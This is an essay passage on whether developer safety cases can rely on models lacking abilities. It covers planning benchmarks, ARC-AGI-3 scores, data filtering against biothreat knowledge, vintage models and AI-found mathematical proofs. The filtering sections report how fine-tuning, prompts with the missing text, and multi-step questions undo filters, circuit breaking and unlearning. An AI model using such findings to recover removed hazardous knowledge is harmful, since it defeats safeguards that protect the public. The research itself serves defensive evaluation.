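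### Longer tasks and larger maps

Two studies from 2026 avoided this problem by controlling the relevant training data. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on invented recipes. In one of their three worlds, a crystal and a fern combine into a quartz solution, which may be an ingredient in another recipe. The model must make a target item from a set of materials, some of them useless. An item can have several recipes, so the model must decide what to make first and which ingredients to use.

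The researchers called tasks of one to five steps short, six to eight middle, and nine or more long. They gave the model eight attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Men and colleagues trained a model only on short tasks, and it solved 93 percent of new short tasks, less than 1 percent of middle-length tasks and no long ones. When they added 5 percent of their middle-length examples to the training data, success on middle-length tasks rose to 52 percent.

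Models needed more data to solve long tasks. A model trained on all the short and middle examples solved only 2.7 percent of the long tasks. Adding 5 percent of the long examples raised this to 11 percent, and adding half of them raised it to 79 percent. So a few examples only partly taught models to solve tasks in the next range of lengths, and models needed examples from each range.

Liang and colleagues' model extended to longer chains much more easily, but it had broad earlier training, and its problems listed the operations to perform. Men and colleagues' model had neither advantage. Models may well generalize worst at choosing the steps, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

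Models that wrote out how each action would change the situation before acting beat models that named the action directly by 46 percentage points on long tasks, but by only 9 on short ones. When two-thirds of the examples contained poor decisions, success on medium and long tasks fell to almost zero.

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of format. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 small maps, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 squares, on which a player must reach a treasure without falling into a lake. They varied only how the maps were described and how the reasoning was written out, and tested the model on maps as large as 10 by 10.

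On larger maps where the treasure was farther away than in any training example, most versions of the model had scores that fell to nearly zero. These included versions that answered directly and those that only described each move in words. Versions that worked with coordinates did far better, and the best averaged 83 percent. Showing the model several correct routes for each training map raised the best result to 91 percent.

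If generalization depended only on which problems were in the training data, these models should have performed similarly. A tester who tried only the verbal format would have concluded that the model couldn't plan beyond the distances it was trained on, but changing how it wrote its reasoning would have shown that this was wrong.

Even with the good formats, accuracy dropped sharply when the shortest route had many turns or required moving in three or four different directions. The model had learned to cross larger maps but not to follow winding routes. Further fine-tuning on complicated maps restored much of the lost accuracy.

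A developer could cite either study as evidence that planning ability has limits. But a modest number of new examples moved those limits, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and so did a change in the format of the reasoning.

### Games without instructions

In all the tests so far, the model knew the goal, and the prompt or the training data supplied the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games released in March 2026, supplies neither. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

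The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. It also compared the games with one another, and considered two games probably too similar if one program that could play both was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The official scores come from private games, which the designers made harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

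The score measures efficiency. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person would get 1 percent for that level. In practice, the official test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes is worth at least about 4 percent. An overall score below 1 percent therefore means that a model failed nearly everything.

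The strongest models at launch scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of two slightly later models, which also scored below 1 percent. In one common failure, a model understood an action's immediate effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
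| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. The standard scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

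The two setups differ in what they carry over between turns. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model selects, while the adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize describes nothing in the adapted setup that is specific to these games.

Astra's near-perfect result required both the better memory, as this gap shows, and the better model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory, which tripled its low score but still left it far behind Astra. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore right to credit the harness but wrong to rule out the model.

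Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks, where a system can't easily check whether it has succeeded.

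### Could practice on similar games explain the scores?

A company could generate a huge number of similar games, let a model play them, and train it on the successful attempts. The private games would then be new in their details but close to something the model had practised.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. A model can repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own reasoning. With millions of puzzles, the training data covers the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model needs to adapt little to solve a new one. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, where 3 stands for green, although the prompt never mentioned the code or the benchmark.

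Preparation helps with the new games too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a competition for systems built to play them scored 72.56 percent. The official scores also jumped after the release of the public games, when anyone could have started making imitations. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and without its training data they can't rule out heavy practice.

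Practice could teach a model to test each key, track what changes, and treat a marked square as the likely goal. It is less likely to teach the model the particular rules of a private game, unless those games leaked. The foundation admits a small risk of leaks, because it tests commercial models over the internet on a set it calls semi-private.

The same trained GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in the other, so differences in prior practice can't explain that gap either. At least some of its failures in the standard setup came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

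Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They built a scaffold that has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent with no further training. The public games are easier, though, and scaffold builders can study them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a hand-built scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

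Models probably learned general habits of exploration from extensive practice on these or other interactive tasks, then used those habits to work out rules they had not seen. Whether that counts as interpolation depends on how much two games must differ to count as different. To separate the effect of practice from the ability to work out unfamiliar rules, a tester would need a new family of games in another format, released only after the model's training had ended.

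Even if practice explains all of the models' improvement at planning, that does little to support a developer's safety case, because a company can then train models within months to do a kind of planning at which they all fail. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent less than six months later. A developer who had cited the March score as proof of a lasting inability would have been wrong before the autumn.

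## If material is kept out of the training data, is the ability kept out too?

Developers can remove chosen material from the training data before training starts, which is called data filtering. They can then argue that the model can't do what the material teaches because it never saw the material. This argument is much more concrete than the general interpolation claim.

A developer making this argument knows what it removed and doesn't have to guess what the model has read. But the developer still has to show that the model can't reconstruct the missing material from the rest of its training data, and that the model won't get it later from a prompt, a search tool or further training.

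### What filtered models no longer know

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

The filter had two steps. Using a list of specialist terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject, a simple program let through every document with fewer than two of those terms, about 92 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A small text classifier then examined the rest to rescue harmless ones, which added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the program had flagged, 8.42 percent of the documents.

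O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had lost with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Because someone can score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

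The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, in 10,000 steps. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could do the same. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted throughout. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of these added safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from the same articles, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

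This is much stronger evidence of inability than a refusal or a failed test. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the models' original training. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could continue for much longer.

The result is also weak evidence on whether models only interpolate. Some of the test questions are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment. Even a brilliant scientist who had never read about the experiment couldn't work out the answer from general principles. A developer who relies on a model not knowing such facts needs to claim only that they are hard to guess, which is a weaker claim than that models only interpolate.

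Filtered models can still use the missing information when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and asked each one with and without the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. With the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary. Because they had designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary, the test does not show that filtered models could carry out a difficult project with the information.

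O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model may offer little extra help. This seems right for an expert. A novice might find the information but not understand it, and explaining difficult texts is one of the things language models do best.

### How much training undoes a filter?

No filter catches everything, and models can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2 trained on English web pages, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning, such a filter can delete the medical phrase and keep the gardening advice. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject,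 and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, the most closely related subject.

They measured the effect by how much computing power the filter wastes:

slowdown = (computing power the filtered model used) / (computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering whole documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and filtering tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Performance in biology fell slightly, and more distant subjects showed no loss. The slowdown also grew with model size, so there was no sign, at these sizes, that larger models make better use of the material left after filtering.

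In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model against it. They removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20 percent of all tokens, and set aside the most strongly medical of these. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the set-aside documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to make the model predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

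| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering plus suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At about one billion parameters, DETER required over 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But the absolute amounts are small, since a hundred thousand tokens is roughly one book and two million is about twenty books.

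One book could undo the filter in this experiment, while 300 million tokens failed to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments used different models and subjects, but they also defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi considered the filter undone once the model could predict the wording of medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could. Much of that ability is probably vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts, and a model can learn to sound like a biologist without knowing them. A developer who reports that its filter resists fine-tuning should therefore say what the attacker was trying to restore, because the same filter could look nearly useless or very strong depending on the test.

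### Inferring what was left out

A filter could also fail without an attacker, if the model worked out the missing facts from hints in the remaining text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single statement revealed what the place was. The researchers then asked the model to name it.

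The answer was Paris. Across five such cities, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the country and its typical food. In another task, the model was trained on the results of individual coin tosses and had to report how biased the coin was. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 tosses at a 90 percent confidence level, so the model must have combined many separate examples. When given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both tasks, though it was not allowed to reason in writing there either.

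This challenges the claim that a model can know only what its training documents state. Later work extended the finding to models' own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that models fine-tuned to choose the risky option could sometimes describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described them that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that models also absorb more from sources that later training data shows to be reliable.

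Still, the city experiment favoured the model. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is, how far it is from Sydney and what people eat there, and lacked only the fact that City 50337 was another name for it. If the developer had removed all of European geography, the distances would have identified a place the model knew nothing about. The training examples were also uniform and numerous, about 5,000 for each city, whereas real hints are scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at every task they gave to both, so that judgment may not hold for today's models.

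How much a developer removes therefore matters. If they remove one dangerous fact but leave the material around it, a model may be able to recover the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives an example with small models and harmless facts. A model trained on web text answered 18.8 percent of the questions about facts that its training data supported. Removing the text behind those facts lowered the score by only 3.7 points. We can't tell whether the model inferred the answers, guessed them from clues in the names or learned them from text that the filter had missed. The distinction hardly matters for a safety case, because the model could still give the answers.

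Removing a whole subject from the training data leaves fewer clues, but also takes away more that legitimate users want. Removing knowledge after training is harder than keeping it out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that when a model no longer reveals something in answer to a direct question, questions that require several steps of reasoning can still draw it out.

### Reinventing known algorithms

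Some missing knowledge can be derived, at least in principle. For example, someone who understands a problem can invent an algorithm to solve it and check that it works. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose 20 classic algorithms and trained models to forget each one. They gave the models a programming problem that called for the forgotten algorithm. Each model could run code and received comments on its failed attempts from a copy of itself. A solution counted only if it was correct and fast enough.

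The three models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Without hints, there were 9 of the 20 algorithms that no model ever recovered. The models often reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. The two that reason in writing before they answer succeeded 56 and 88 percent of the time. None of the models ever reinvented Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, whose central trick is much less obvious.

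When given a step-by-step explanation in plain language, both models solved at least some of the problems for every algorithm. On Strassen's, the larger model's success rate rose from 0 to 88 percent. So the models could still turn an idea into a working program, but they had lacked the idea behind the algorithm.

The experiment also compared two models of the same family and size, only one of which was trained to reason at length. The model with this training recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms without hints, and the other recovered 6. Better reasoning can thus make up for some missing knowledge, so a filter that works for one model may not work for its successor.

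Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because forgetting of this kind is never complete. It is a weak limit on language models in general, because the models tested were small and frontier models have since found mathematics that nobody knew before.

### Models trained on old text

Filtering by date is a cleaner way to withhold knowledge, because text written before 1930 can't describe a programming language that appeared in 1991. A vintage model trains only on text from before a chosen date, so if it answers a question about something later correctly, the answer must come from later text that leaked into the training data, from the prompt or from its own reasoning. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*,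 such instructions don't reliably suppress what the model knows about later events.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether such models could learn Python from examples alone. Each prompt showed a few functions and asked for a new one, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

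The vintage models solved some problems and improved slowly with size, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which is full of code. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

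Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts a one-character change could also turn up by luck. The test does show that a model can use a kind of material even if none of it was in the training text, provided the prompt introduces it. This is close to what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues would predict, because the model relies mostly on the examples in the prompt.

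Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters, is a small step in that direction for physics around the birth of quantum theory. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model is given evidence about phenomena that classical physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to reason about why the physics of its time fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version does better, according to the card. The card gives no scale for the score, so we can't tell from it how close the model came to the modern explanation.

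The model gets a lot of help in this test. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which of them would overturn their theories. In the test, the person who wrote the prompt has already picked out the important one and presented it as a contradiction. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning about physics, and whoever designed the rewards presumably knew where the reasoning should lead.

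Its training text wasn't all from before 1900 either. A related card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard base model includes some later data, and offers a stricter version without it. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes the starting point for the project's physics models and lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then, Max Planck had proposed that energy comes in small packets, and Hendrik Lorentz had published equations that reappear in Einstein's special relativity, so a good answer from such a model could come partly from memory.

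### Leaks and weak models

Text from after the cutoff gets into training data surprisingly easily. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and gives some information about the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took particular care to avoid this with their model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from 54 billion tokens of text, most of it from books in Harvard's library. They also built their chat training data from the words of old documents, because answers written by a modern model would introduce modern language.

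TypewriterLM had nevertheless learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to the library catalogue, which may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. A journal that started before 1913 could therefore bring volumes from many decades later into the training data.

Luo and colleagues also compared several vintage models, with GPT-2 XL from 2019 as one of the modern baselines. The science questions in the table come from a difficult grade-school set, on which guessing scores about 25 percent. A model counted as recalling an event if it could add something correct to the description in the question.

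| Model | Parameters | Latest intended text | Science questions | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 28.2% | – | – |

(The science scores are for the base models, and the recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions.)

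The last column can understate leakage, because a model that remembers little will also reveal few leaks. TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events that its training text should have covered. If it recalls leaked events equally well, the 0.6 percent in the last column would correspond to leaks covering roughly 3 percent of later events. That is still low, but a single leaked textbook could spoil a test of whether a model can discover something.

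The science scores are a more serious obstacle to conclusions about discovery. The base model of GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on school science, so if its descendants fail to derive quantum theory, we can't tell whether the old text limits them or they are just weak models. Talkie is stronger, but part of its weakness comes from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Comparing a model trained on old text with one trained on modern text therefore tests the effect of the text's quality as well as its date.

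The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the ones that now need safety cases. For now, vintage models can show that some generalization beyond the training text is possible, but their failures are poor evidence about what a frontier model could do.

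### Missing facts and missing reasoning

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the facts or because it can't reason well enough to use them. Filtering removes facts but leaves most of the reasoning ability in place, because models learn to reason from the rest of their training data and later from reinforcement learning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general abilities and answered well when given the relevant text. The models that had forgotten Strassen's method could still program it from an explanation.

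An argument from filtering is therefore strongest when the harm requires particular facts that people discovered through long experiments, that a model can't derive, and that an attacker can't easily find and paste into a prompt. Parts of biology may meet these conditions. Computer hacking fits them much less well, because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skills. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that can read code, run it and see what breaks could rediscover some of them. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would ruin the model for its main commercial use.

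Filtering is also less effective for an agent that can search the web, because the agent may find the filtered material there. The developer could block the search tool from certain material, or let only trusted users reach it, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. But the safety case would then rest partly on access controls, and the claim that the model lacks the ability would hold only while those controls worked.

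A reviewer would need to know exactly what the developer removed, and current reports rarely include that detail. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of the method, the amount of text or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. It lists duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content among the material removed, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future models. Filtering of that kind gives a developer no grounds for claiming that the training data contained no information on how to cause a catastrophe.

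## What do AI's new mathematical results show?

One way to make sure that a model hasn't seen an answer is to train it only on old text, but models trained this way are weak. Another is to give it an unsolved mathematical problem, which works with the strongest current models. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, and specialists would almost certainly have noticed a published solution to a famous problem.

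AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. People and machines divided the work differently in each of the three cases below.

### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one, and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

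Erdős found a better grid by changing the spacing. In an ordinary grid, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 reduces these distances to 1 and gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the number of pairs stays below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1.

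OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs can reach n^1.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

Each point of a grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many larger systems of this kind, whose numbers need more coordinates and form a grid in a high-dimensional space. One can flatten this grid onto the plane. Erdős enlarged the grid within one number system, whereas the model kept the region's size fixed and used systems with more and more coordinates. It chose systems in which a number of size one in one coordinate has size one in all of them, so flattening preserves the unit distances.

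*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and traces its ingredients. Number theorists already knew how to build infinite towers of suitable number systems, and coding theorists had used them. The new step was to apply such a tower to this problem. Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians on the paper, explains that experts could easily miss this step because the natural generalization uses one fixed number system. It gives Erdős's old result whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of adding coordinates, but found the idea "very scary".

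The model produced the mathematical argument in one go. People chose the problem, checked the proof and made it simpler and more general.

Mathematicians disagree about how original the counterexample was. Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found it with a similar amount of work, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. W. T. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the counterexample, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", "generalize the known construction" and "let the number of coordinates grow". Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short, and that a 2010s breakthrough on a related problem about distances would have needed a longer one.

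An expert without a hint can also try every possibility. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, there are 2^k combinations, or about a thousand for k = 10. Trying them all is impractical for someone who needs a month per attempt, but easy for a system that can make a thousand attempts at once.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take several complex numbers and return just as many, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds anything, so two inputs close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too.

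In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a map that breaks this rule:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0).

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer.

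Blind search would probably not have found the counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, so a search would have at most 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. But a small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly, so it can't turn one way of splitting the cubic into another. Multiplication therefore gives different results for nearby pairs and the same result for some distant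 ones, which is what a counterexample needs. The remaining step is to reduce the problem to three dimensions. One of the possible reductions happens to produce a space that polynomial formulas can straighten into ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason for this.

The tools in Tao's explanation are all standard, including factoring polynomials, which students learn at school, but the combination was new. Tao explains why the map works but not how Fable arrived at it, so we can't tell whether the model used the same reasoning.

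### The Riemann hypothesis

A known formula closely estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number N. For one trillion, it is off by only about 38,000 out of about 37.6 billion primes. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than √N.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof written with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found in a separate check that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

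A person contributed much more to this result than to the unit distance result. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since student days. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on what happened from there: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

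The proof is based on a method Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, you might construct a polynomial of degree 100 that is zero ten times over at every solution, meaning that its first nine derivatives are zero there too. This polynomial has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so the equation has at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it is hard to see what "ten times over" could mean for them.

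Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would serve as one repetition. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested about √X lifts, a number that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls that in March, Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Nobody can yet say which of these the proof contains. Rubinstein is compiling a list of the published results it uses, along with an explanation that is already 265 pages long and still unfinished.

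Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately shared a draft proof of about 900 pages months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, it uses a different approach and is far from ready, so it doesn't explain where Claude's proof came from.

### The count of solved problems

Three famous successes could be lucky exceptions. To check, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. The record for a single year had been four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was less than 32.

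Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because a machine might come across one without deep insight. A count of results on the top 300 problems gives little support to the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

An October release by OpenAI shows failures as well as successes. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. It described 63 percent of these results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases, and later withdrew three. The model therefore made some progress on about 9 percent of the problems, using roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing for each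 result.

### Known techniques and expert help

A sceptic could still reply that the proofs only recombine known techniques, and there is good evidence for that. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from another field. Sauer had used it in a paper with a colleague, and a third mathematician had extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appeared in two of OpenAI's October solutions, though Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart". Sauer also calls those solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians reuse techniques in much the same way, and Sauer repeats the common saying that each of them has only a few tricks.

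A second reply is that experts guided the models. This is a fair point about the Riemann hypothesis, where choosing the setting may have been a large part of the work. It is much weaker for unit distance, where the model worked alone once it had the problem. The October results fall in between, because a prompt can contain a valuable hint and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them.

Hints also matter in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds. About 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution in 88 hours in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what should count as an AI discovery when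 so much human research came first. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with the most useful hint, which was knowing which approach would work. They still had to write a long new proof, but the result would be weaker evidence that they could have found the approach themselves.

### Which limits the results refute

The results show that models do more than copy text. The simplest evidence is the Jacobian map, which is three lines long, correct and absent from the earlier literature.

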